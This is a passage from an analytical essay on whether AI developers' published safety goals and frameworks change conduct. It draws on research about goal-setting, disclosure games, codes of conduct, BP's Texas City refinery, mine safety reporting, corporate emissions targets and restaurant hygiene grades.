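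A developer that grades its own safety goals could mislead readers in the same way, and it may not need to lie if a goal is worded as loosely as Anthropic's "strong majority" of improvements. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when people are close to a goal or a deadline, and four of Anthropic's open goals are due within a month of each other this winter.

The students were anonymous, however, whereas many employees will know whether a company has met its goal. Schweitzer and colleagues think that goals may not increase dishonesty much where other people can see the results and hold someone responsible for them. Anthropic has also admitted some shortfalls, such as missing physical security controls in its research environment. False reports within the company may be the greater danger. If ten teams each narrowly miss a goal and report that they met it, executives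 could publish a false result that they believe. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone outside each team measure its results.

### Has goal setting gone wild?

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and largely ignored the harm they can do. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the main theory of goal setting, replied the same year that the critics had relied on anecdotes and poor scholarship.

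In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set difficult goals for the advisers in its car repair shops. California regulators found that the shops had carried out unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and the chairman of Sears admitted that its way of setting goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". Locke and Latham were right to be wary of such anecdotes, since nobody knows how many unnecessary repairs the shops would have made without the goals. But their objection hardly applies to the word puzzle experiment, because students were chosen at random to receive a goal.

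The later meta-analysis supports Locke and Latham's claim that goals work, but it found a smaller effect than earlier reviews did. The trials it combined measured performance, so it does not show how often goals lead people to cheat. A company that wants the benefit of goals without exaggerated results should probably spend as much effort on checking results as on choosing goals.

### How readers interpret silence

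Readers could protect themselves against a developer's selective reporting by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. In theory, this would force honest companies to disclose almost everything. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people make this assumption.

Participants played in pairs. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If receivers had always guessed 1 when shown nothing, every sender with a higher number would have earned more by showing it.

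Senders tended to show high numbers and hide low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden. Suppose senders hide only 1s and 2s, and hide both equally often. The hidden numbers then average 1.5. A receiver who treats silence as uninformative guesses 3, the midpoint of the whole range, which is 1.5 too high. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, so they had good reason to keep hiding low numbers.

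*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes this kind of mistake to receivers failing to ask, before they guess, which senders would have chosen to show nothing. People can skip this step even when they fully understand the rules.

Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety documents rarely get such feedback, because developers seldom reveal what they redacted. Even Anthropic's admission about its contractors' missing filters would have taught readers little about how to interpret silence, because the company hadn't known about the problem and so hadn't chosen to hide it.

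In the game, a sender's only reason to stay silent was a low number, while a developer may have an innocent reason for a redaction. Researchers could use a real document to measure how much redactions mislead readers. Anthropic could give its full Risk Report to some newly hired specialists and the public version to others, then ask both groups how much they agree with the report's conclusions. If readers of the public version were much more confident that the risk was low, the redactions would be misleading, whatever the reasons for them.

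### Disclosures that are true but complicated

A developer can disclose everything and still confuse readers. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) changed the game so that senders had to report their secret number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. For example, a sender could show 3 or a long string of positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. Receivers had limited time to work out the sum.

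Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this usually benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes. In 2018 the researchers concluded that receivers understood why senders did this. In the abstract of the published version of *Complex Disclosure* (2021), they acknowledged that some receivers were naive about the senders' motives or overconfident in their own ability to do the sums. Confident readers may be harder to help, because a warning that companies sometimes hide bad news in long documents won't persuade people who think they have understood every page.

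Readers cannot use the experiment to judge whether a particular developer is being complicated on purpose. Its senders had no innocent reason to use a long string of numbers, while a company may need many pages to describe accurately how it tests for biological risks. Honest documents can still confuse readers, as OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks and Anthropic's footnote about skilled insiders do. A goal with a date is much easier to understand, but it becomes harder to follow if the company changes it and explains the change on another page.

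People who could understand a complicated disclosure may also choose not to read it. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players could analyse an extra disclosure and had an incentive to match one another's choices, like the teams or traders in Morris and Shin's model. The incentive to match made capable players less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially if they believed that others would not understand it.

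An investor who mainly wants to predict what others will pay for a company's shares may therefore ignore a detailed safety framework, because other investors probably won't read it. Regulators and safety researchers have less reason to copy other readers, so they may be more willing to read it closely.

The receivers had to add up numbers alone, but a careful reader of a real disclosure can publish the answer for everyone else. Other people still have to notice it. AI Lab Watch described one of OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards as ambiguous in a footnote, but OpenAI did not clarify the safeguard before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A legislator can also ask an AI model to summarise a long framework, although no summary can restore redacted text.

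## Surveys of employees: whether written policies reach the workforce

Researchers have also surveyed employees at companies with written priorities, values, ethical rules or safety standards. Unlike most people in the goal experiments, these employees had bosses and product launches to worry about. Hardly any of the surveys were done at AI developers, and most record what employees believe about their company, which may differ from what happens there.

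### Can managers name their company's priorities?

Donald Sull of MIT and his colleagues asked managers to list their company's top priorities. Most of the companies had between three and five. *No One Knows Your Strategy* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2018) reports that across 124 organisations, only 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could name three, even with five tries. Fortune's *Your Boss Probably Has No Clue What Your Company's Top Priorities Are* (2015) reports a similar figure, about one-third, from an earlier survey of more than 11,000 senior managers at over 400 companies.

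One technology company with more than 10,000 employees had kept the same five priorities for two years, and its chief executive talked about them regularly. In the company's own staff survey, 97% of senior leaders said they clearly understood its priorities. When Sull's team asked the same people to write them down, only a quarter could list three, and a third, including two members of the top team, could not list any.

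An AI developer would therefore learn very little by asking its staff whether they understood its safety roadmap, and would have to ask them what was in it. Senior people are also poor judges of how many staff a message has reached. At the typical company, 51% of the top team could list the priorities, compared with 22% of the executives who reported to them, and top teams rated their company's shared understanding much higher than everyone else did. Karnofsky's account of common knowledge at Anthropic comes from someone close to the top, although he also answered questions from many teams and may have been better informed than most executives.

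People can follow a plan without being able to recite it. An engineer who connects systems to a central log needs to know about only one Roadmap goal. A named project with a date is probably easier to remember than a broad corporate priority.

The best predictor of whether managers knew the priorities was whether their bosses consistently explained why the team's goals mattered to the team and to the whole company. MIT Sloan Management Review estimates that an otherwise average company would move into the top quarter for shared understanding if all its managers did this. The estimate is based on correlations, and bosses may find their goals easier to explain at companies where people already agree. But only half of the executives just below the top team said their boss did this, so most companies could try it before sending more emails about their goals.

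### Advertised values and what employees see

Knowing a company's written policies is not much use if its managers ignore them. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) collected the values that the large American companies in the S&P 500 advertised on their websites. About 80% advertised innovation, and 70% advertised integrity. Advertising these values had almost no relationship with a company's performance, except that companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers. An earlier draft reported that advertised values were also uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

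The researchers then used surveys in which about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. Companies rated higher on this statement tended to have a higher Tobin's Q, a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets.

Employees who are happy with their pay may agree with every favourable statement on a form, a bias known as the halo effect. Guiso and colleagues tried to remove it by controlling for answers to a statement that had little to do with integrity. A rise of one standard deviation in the integrity rating went with a rise in Tobin's Q of 0.19 standard deviations when the control was "This is a physically safe place to work", and 0.47 when it was "I can be myself around here". Both associations were positive, but their size depended on the choice of control, which is debatable. A profitable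 company may also find it easier to keep its promises to staff, and the researchers acknowledge that only a field experiment could convincingly prove that integrity improves performance.

They also found that companies listed on a stock exchange scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on the integrity statement than similar private companies. One possible reason is that employees can hear what a chief executive tells investors. Staff and outsiders both read a safety roadmap too, and an announcement that reassures customers may seem exaggerated to the engineers who did the work.

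A second study, *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), compared official values with what employees wrote about their companies on the review site Glassdoor. It covered nine values at 444 companies and concluded that there was no correlation between how much a company emphasised a value and how favourably its employees discussed it. This is slightly too strong, because the positive correlations for agility, innovation and respect were statistically significant, according to a note at the end of the article. All the correlations were very weak, however, and four were negative.

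People who post reviews are not a random sample of employees, and a company may advertise respect because it has a problem with bullying. The larger difficulty in applying these results to AI developers is that values such as integrity have no deadline and no one responsible for delivering them. The results are therefore more worrying for a safety framework full of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" than for a list of dated projects.

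### Codes of conduct and the manager down the hall

A company's code of conduct resembles a safety framework in that it tells people what they may and may not do. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether such codes work. Codes were effective in 35% of the studies, had a weak effect in 16%, and had no significant effect in 33%. Most of the rest had mixed results, and one suggested that a code could do harm.

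The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Some researchers asked students to make a decision immediately after reading a code, while others asked managers whether their own company's code worked. Managers tended to say they were satisfied with it, including 91% in one 1980 survey. Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective records, such as legal actions against companies.

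Even with good records, comparisons between companies can be misleading, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code. If companies with codes break the law as often as others, the codes may have achieved nothing, or they may have reduced lawbreaking at the worst companies to the average rate. Following the same company over time helps with this problem. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, Kaptein and a colleague found that damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. The result is encouraging, but six months is short, and Kaptein and Schwartz warn that early enthusiasm for a code can fade.

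Kaptein later tried to separate the effect of having a code from the effect of what managers do with it, in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (2009). The survey covered 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees. They reported how often in the past year they had seen or learned first-hand of various kinds of misconduct, and answered questions about their employer's code. In the table, a negative number means that a factor was associated with less misconduct. The last column shows each association after adjusting for the other factors.

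| Factor | Correlation with observed misconduct | Link after accounting for the others |
|---|---|---|
| The employee knows of a code | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| How often the company communicates about it | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| How many issues the code covers | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| How clear, accessible and useful the communication is | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| Whether senior managers act on it | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Whether local managers act on it | −0.52 | −0.37 |

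The existence of a code explained only about 2% of the variation in misconduct. The published version of *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) reports that all the factors together explained 32%. When employees thought neither senior nor local managers acted on the code, nothing else about it made a detectable difference.

Kaptein suggests that the small positive numbers in the last column appear because people who know the rules better notice more violations. A company may also send more reminders because it has already found a problem. The numbers therefore may not mean that codes and reminders cause misconduct.

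The strong result for local managers also deserves some suspicion, because Kaptein assessed managers partly by asking employees whether their managers would ever authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals. Someone who has watched a manager do that will report both misconduct and a bad manager, so the two answers are bound to agree. Kaptein recognises that misconduct could affect people's opinion of their managers but doesn't think it very likely. This effect seems quite likely to have made the link between managers and misconduct look stronger than it is.

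A 1982 experiment described by Kaptein and Schwartz avoids this problem because the researchers decided what the code contained. Participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Half of them learned that the company's code covered this situation and protected anyone who told the boss's superior. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. The scenario was hypothetical, but a real boss would presumably be harder to defy.

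Anthropic relies on staff to object if a public Risk Report is misleading, so it also matters whether written rules make people more willing to speak up. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a survey of 613 American management accountants, found that those at companies with a code perceived less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report it.

### The safety rule that supervisors enforce

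Suppose a factory has a written rule that workers must switch off a machine before clearing a jam. The supervisor repeats the rule every Monday, but on Thursday, when an order is late, he watches someone reach into the running machine and says nothing. Everyone on the shift has now learned that they can break the rule when an order is late, and they will probably do so next time.

The organisational psychologist Dov Zohar built a research programme on this difference. He used the term "safety climate" for employees' shared sense of how much safety really matters where they work. In his account, workers learn this mostly from what their supervisors do when safety conflicts with speed or cost. Two teams under the same company policy can therefore come to different conclusions, and the policy has little influence over a team whose supervisor treats it as optional.

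Many studies have found fewer injuries where safety climate is better, but an accident can also change what workers think of their employer. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries, so part of the link seems to come from injuries changing workers' attitudes. Climate still predicted injuries to some extent, and the most reliable predictor was workers' belief that management was committed to safety.

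Zohar had already tested the idea more directly in an experiment published in 2002. Supervisors received weekly feedback, based on interviews with their workers, about how often they had discussed safety with them. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures. Supervisors who got the feedback talked about safety more, while those in comparison groups did not change. In the teams whose supervisors got feedback, minor injuries fell and more workers wore their earplugs. This is better evidence that supervisors' behaviour affects safety than any of the surveys provide, because the researchers changed that behaviour, without having to rewrite the company's safety policy, and observed what happened.

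Minor injuries are frequent enough to count every month, but an AI developer hopes never to see the disaster its framework describes. Its managers could still find out what team leads do when a safety task and a launch fall in the same week. If a lead tells an engineer to leave the logging until January, the engineer learns more about the goal from that instruction than from the Roadmap.

### Texas City

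On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent study of its safety culture, and BP formed and paid for a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Its charter did not allow it to assign blame for the explosion, so its findings describe how the company worked, not what caused the accident.

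BP's stated safety goal was "no accidents, no harm to people". It had more than 400 documents on engineering practice and 13 sets of minimum expectations for particular refinery processes, which it had called standards until 2004. When BP issued a new set, each refinery had 90 days to compare it with existing practice and plan any changes. The refinery's manager then largely decided how quickly to make them, although the company's refining leaders had to approve.

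The goal covered two very different kinds of danger. Personal safety is about accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once. BP concentrated on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rate, then mistook this improvement for evidence that its refineries were under control. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had not made sure its managers and workers understood what it expected of them on process safety.

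An operator could have memorized BP's goal and still not known whether to shut down a unit over a faulty alarm. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they judge their safety by events that happen often enough to count. A drop in successful jailbreaks, for example, would be little evidence of whether an insider could steal a company's model.

In May 2006 the panel anonymously surveyed employees and contractors at the BP refineries. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part. They responded to 65 statements, including one that workers generally didn't bother to report minor incidents and near misses. Some statements were favourable to the company and others critical, so nobody could give BP a good score just by agreeing with everything.

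The panel also set a higher standard than most staff surveys do. A company might be content if 60% of its employees liked their bosses, but the panel thought BP should pay more attention wherever unfavourable answers approached 20%. If a fifth of a refinery's workers think that raising a safety concern is pointless, the refinery may miss an important warning.

The panel compared the five refineries using the survey, interviews and site visits. Managers and workers had a very open and trusting relationship at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and a generally good one at Carson, in California. BP had not established such a relationship at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, though it seemed to be improving at two of the three. All five refineries had the same owner and the same corporate goal, so the written policy can't explain the difference. How refinery managers applied the policy may explain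 some of it, but the sites also differed in other ways. The panel found people tolerating serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, including Cherry Point and Carson.

Workers answered the survey almost 14 months after the explosion, which may have made them more critical of BP and may also have led managers to behave better. The questionnaire was new, so the panel could not compare BP with other companies or with its own past. The panel treated the answers as evidence of what workers believed and checked conditions in other ways, including technical reviews and more than 340,000 pages of documents.

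In one of those reviews, the panel's consultants found a clear case of a written warning that led to no action. A rupture disk is a thin seal that bursts to release dangerous pressure, and at Whiting several of them sat below relief valves on a tower. Pressure trapped between the disk and the valve can stop the disk from bursting when it should. In March 2006 the consultants found pressure there. They then read two years of the refinery's quarterly logs and found that operators had recorded the same fault in seven of the eight places every quarter. Nobody had fixed it, but BP did so quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

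The panel also criticised BP because its headquarters had sent the refineries so many well-intentioned programmes that staff were overloaded. The overload may have made the refineries less safe. An AI developer that revises its framework five times in a year should probably worry about this too.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later did its own investigation and blamed the disaster on organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. Among other things, it wanted the company to add a director with expertise in process safety and adopt new measures of safety performance.

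### When a gap lasts

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's documents and its work. In the classic explanation, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because regulators, customers and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. Following every policy strictly would often get in the way of the work, so an organisation can keep the policies, let people work as they think best, and not inspect the results too closely. Nobody has to lie, since everyone can assume in good faith that their colleagues are following the policies.

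Decoupling fits some of what happened at BP. Refinery managers had wide discretion, and the company did not reliably check that they followed its own standards on inspections, alarms and emergency shutdown equipment. But BP also seems to have sincerely misread its injury figures, and the panel did not find enough information to decide whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Decoupling explains why an organisation might prefer not to look at a problem better than it explains why one would look carefully at the wrong number and feel reassured.

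The distinction between error and decoupling also matters at AI developers. Anthropic corrected the problem with its contractors' filters after noticing it, which looks more like an error than decoupling, at least if the company now searches for similar gaps. A developer that kept announcing safety goals without assigning anyone to check them would fit Meyer and Rowan's theory much better.

Frequent announcements would not show which kind of company it was. Kaptein cites a 1999 study which found that communication about ethics was the part of a company's ethics programme most easily disconnected from everyday practice. This makes sense, because another email to all staff takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to delay a product. Employees have much better reason to believe in a written safety goal when a manager delays a product for it.

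## Studies of company disclosure: whether publication changes conduct and whether anyone checks

Employees can watch what their managers do, but outsiders usually see only what a company publishes. If publication changes a company's conduct, it is probably because outsiders react or managers expect them to. Economists have studied the effects of disclosure on mine accidents, carbon emissions and restaurant kitchens, where they can measure results at many companies over several years.

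A before-and-after comparison would mislead researchers. Suppose a law makes some mining companies publish their injuries, and injuries at their mines then fall from 10 to 7 a year. Better machinery may have made every mine safer. If injuries also fell from 10 to 8 at similar mines that the law didn't cover, the law probably accounts for only one of the three injuries avoided. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that injuries in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether injuries in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

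### Mine safety records that were already public

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rules and summarises them in *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). A company that operates a mine must include certain safety violations, penalties and deaths in its regular financial reports. It must also file a separate report when inspectors issue it certain serious orders.

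Almost all of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines for the federal government, had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. Any effect of the law therefore had to come from repeating the information in another place.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. According to their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, the law covered 151 companies, and the analysis of safety violations included 2,726 of their mines and 23,533 others.

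Citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries per hour worked fell by about 13%. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker, or kept one off work for at least a week. At the average injury rate, that drop means about one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

Covered coal mines also produced 7.1% less coal per hour of labour, which the researchers estimate cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* and the working paper's abstract both describe this as a 0.9% drop in productivity, which understates how much output was lost as safety improved. The lost output makes the safety result more believable, because a company that had only changed its paperwork would have kept mining at the same speed.

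Christensen and colleagues considered three other explanations. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, fell as well, which suggests that inspectors were not recording severe citations as minor ones to keep them out of financial reports. The researchers also found no increase in listed companies' sales of their most dangerous mines to private owners, which could have improved the listed companies' records. Finally, listed and private companies had responded in the same way to a law covering every mine that Congress passed after a disaster in 2006. This makes it less likely that public anger after the later explosion put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones.

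This is strong evidence that publication can change conduct. It doesn't show that the law made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely, because BP had also reduced ordinary injuries before the Texas City explosion.

### Why old news can still matter

Before 2010, an investor could in principle have found the mine safety record of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, but only by tracing the ownership of every mine. For example, the inspectorate listed the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming under the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of that company and belonged to MidAmerican Energy, which belonged to Berkshire. Under the new law, Berkshire's annual report includes a table of all its mines.

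A financial filing also reaches people who were not looking for safety records. Analysts and journalists read company filings as part of their jobs, while the inspectorate's website ranked only 54,506th among American websites in 2015. Senior executives must certify the reports every quarter, so they can't easily claim later that they didn't know about a dangerous mine. Some may also be ashamed to sign a report with a bad record in it.

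Christensen and colleagues found some signs that investors noticed. In the five days after inspectors found an imminent danger and ordered miners out, the company's share price barely moved before the law, but fell by an average of 0.7% once the company also had to announce the order in a filing. Mutual funds also reduced their stakes more when a filing repeated the order. Several of these results are barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not measure how much managers' concern for their own reputations contributed. They warn that the effect may not extend to private companies, which have no share price to protect.

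Where information appears also affects how diners use it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

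Like the mine inspectorate's website, Anthropic's log of changes to its safety goals is open to anyone, but a hospital about to renew its contract for Claude probably won't read it. If Anthropic attached the log to the renewal papers, the hospital's purchasing manager might ask why a security goal was late.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) write in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure does good only if readers notice the information, understand it and act on it, and the company then responds to their actions. They call this sequence an "action cycle" in the chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency*. Their Transparency Policy Project adds that both readers and companies must make the information part of their routine decisions. According to a 2009 summary of *Full Disclosure*, the book examined eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant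 to its intended readers.

Whether publication changes a company's conduct depends partly on how the company responds to its customers. If a hospital leaves Anthropic for a competitor because of a missed security goal but says the price was too high, Anthropic may cut its price and do nothing more to meet the goal.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate emissions targets are the closest parallel to dated public safety goals, and many have already come due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the companies' answers to surveys by CDP, which collects climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the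 energy it bought.

| Outcome | Companies | What the company told CDP | Companies with press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | It had met the target | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | It had reached the end date without meeting the target | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | It had stopped reporting on the target before giving a final result | 0 |

Some companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious targets for a later year, so a disappearance did not always mean failure. Among those that had promised an absolute cut, Jiang and colleagues used emissions the companies still disclosed to calculate that 63.2% would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, then about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported a failure. The pandemic explains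 few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

A company can easily stop mentioning a target it has set. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), when 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year. By then the airline had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

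Companies were much more willing to discuss success than failure. Twelve issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

Investors did not noticeably react to the results. Companies that missed their targets also saw no significant fall in their environmental ratings or in the tone of their press coverage, and no significant change in environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was that MSCI, a ratings firm, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures, the researchers could have missed a small penalty, but ratings and the tone of coverage had improved when companies first announced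 their targets. A company could therefore benefit from setting a target and lose very little by missing it.

Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of them had seen that nobody was holding companies to account and never intended to meet their targets. But the companies that cared most may simply have set targets first.

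Unlike the mine study, this one has no comparison group of similar companies not covered by a law. It shows what happened to public targets, but not whether the 633 companies that met theirs would have cut their emissions anyway.

### How similar are safety goals?

A company sets both kinds of target voluntarily, reports its own result, and faces no stated penalty for missing. There are also several differences.

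| Feature | 2020 emissions targets | Anthropic's Roadmap goals |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Greenhouse gas emissions | Something different for each goal |
| Time allowed | More than three years | From about a month to 16 months |
| Where it reports | A survey that other companies also answer | Its own website |
| Goals dropped without notice | Nearly a third of companies dropped theirs | None so far |
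| Similar companies to compare it with | More than 1,000 | None |

Anthropic's record on removing goals is clearly better, since it has so far announced each decision to drop one. But the Roadmap is less than a year old, so its goals have had little time to become embarrassing.

The lack of a common measure is a more serious problem. When a company said nothing about its emissions target, Jiang and colleagues could still calculate whether it had missed the target, because it still disclosed its emissions. If Anthropic stopped mentioning its goal of having AI search all its critical records, nobody outside the company could work out how many of them AI had searched.

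Safety goals probably have more attentive readers, though. Zvi Mowshowitz and a few other specialists read each new Anthropic document closely and would notice if a goal vanished. An airline's emissions target may have had no such reader. It is less clear whether these specialists can make Anthropic do anything, since they mostly buy little from the company and can't regulate it.

### Keeping quiet to avoid criticism

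The press covered three of the companies that missed their targets, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the failure in their own reports. It covered none of the 52 companies whose reports did not admit the failure, and none of the 320 whose targets disappeared. In the days around the articles about their failures, FedEx's shares fell by about 4% relative to expectations and Kraft Heinz's by about 6%. Two share prices are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worry that honest companies may suffer more than those that hide their failures.

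A sensible manager might decide to keep quiet about the company's climate goals to avoid attack, which critics call "greenhushing". Stricter rules do not necessarily prevent this. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies were under more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target did them less harm than missing it. They also acknowledge that companies in other countries may have been reporting lower-quality successes.

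Businesses often choose not to disclose information even when an inspector has already gathered it. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Customers apparently don't assume the worst about a restaurant without a grade, which agrees with the laboratory results on trusting readers.

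Most large American companies still say they have climate targets. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000. Many of the targets are at risk, so the next few years will show how willing these companies are to admit missing them.

AI developers face the same temptation not to look for failures or report them. Anthropic got an unflattering headline about bioweapon filters because it looked for a gap in its contractors' systems, found one and published it. A competitor that had the same gap but never looked for it would have had no bad press. If customers and legislators want more such admissions, they have to treat a company that reports a failure better than one that reports nothing, which is difficult when they don't know what the other company has done.

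### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In November 1997 a television station in Los Angeles used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades after hygiene inspections. Most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the grade in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003) concluded in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant hygiene grades had worked. They reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. They also found that restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades were introduced. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence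 on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that people had cited the food poisoning result in 61% of the debates before adoption.

But Ho and colleagues found that illness in Los Angeles was already returning to normal when the county introduced grades. Southern California had suffered one of the state's worst salmonella outbreaks a few years earlier, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the recovery look like an effect of the grades. Orange County had no grades, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. When the researchers repeated the original calculation as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades that year, they found the same apparent benefit there.

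In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and illness had been falling across it since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any improvement caused by the grades should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually. The outbreak explains the decline much better than the grades do.

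The grades may still have prevented some illness. People rarely go to hospital with food poisoning, and a few outbreaks account for most of those who do. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned in an earlier version of their paper that improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but the scores are now harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. By 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, 83% of the county's restaurants had an A, up from 58% when the programme began. Without the hospital result, nobody can tell how much of that increase came from more generous grading. The mine study is stronger on this point because injuries fell along with citations.

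Fung, Graham and Weil had treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of good disclosure. Most of the steps they described still seem to work, since diners notice a letter in a window, understand it and can walk away. It is unclear whether restaurants respond by cleaning their kitchens or by getting inspectors to grade more leniently. Readers of Anthropic's Roadmap have reason for a similar doubt if the company reports that it is meeting more of its goals, because the company grades its own progress.

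### When disclosure works

Standard measures seem to help a great deal. The economists Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz reviewed research on companies' social and environmental reports in *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (2021). In ECGI's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, they explain that companies follow no agreed standard, so their reports vary too much to use and compare easily. But Leslie told Stanford GSB (2005) that if health insurers were graded as restaurants are, they might chase the grade even where its criteria were wrong for them. AI developers could do the same if everyone judged them by one test of resistance to jailbreaks.

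| Condition | Mine safety records | Restaurant grades | 2020 emissions targets | Anthropic's Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard measure | Citations and injuries | Inspection scores | Emissions | None |
| Comparison group | Mines outside the law | Nearby counties | No group without targets | None |
| Reader with power | Investors | Diners | Investors, but they barely reacted | Board, trust and large customers |
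| Outside checking | Federal inspectors | County inspectors | Little | Little |

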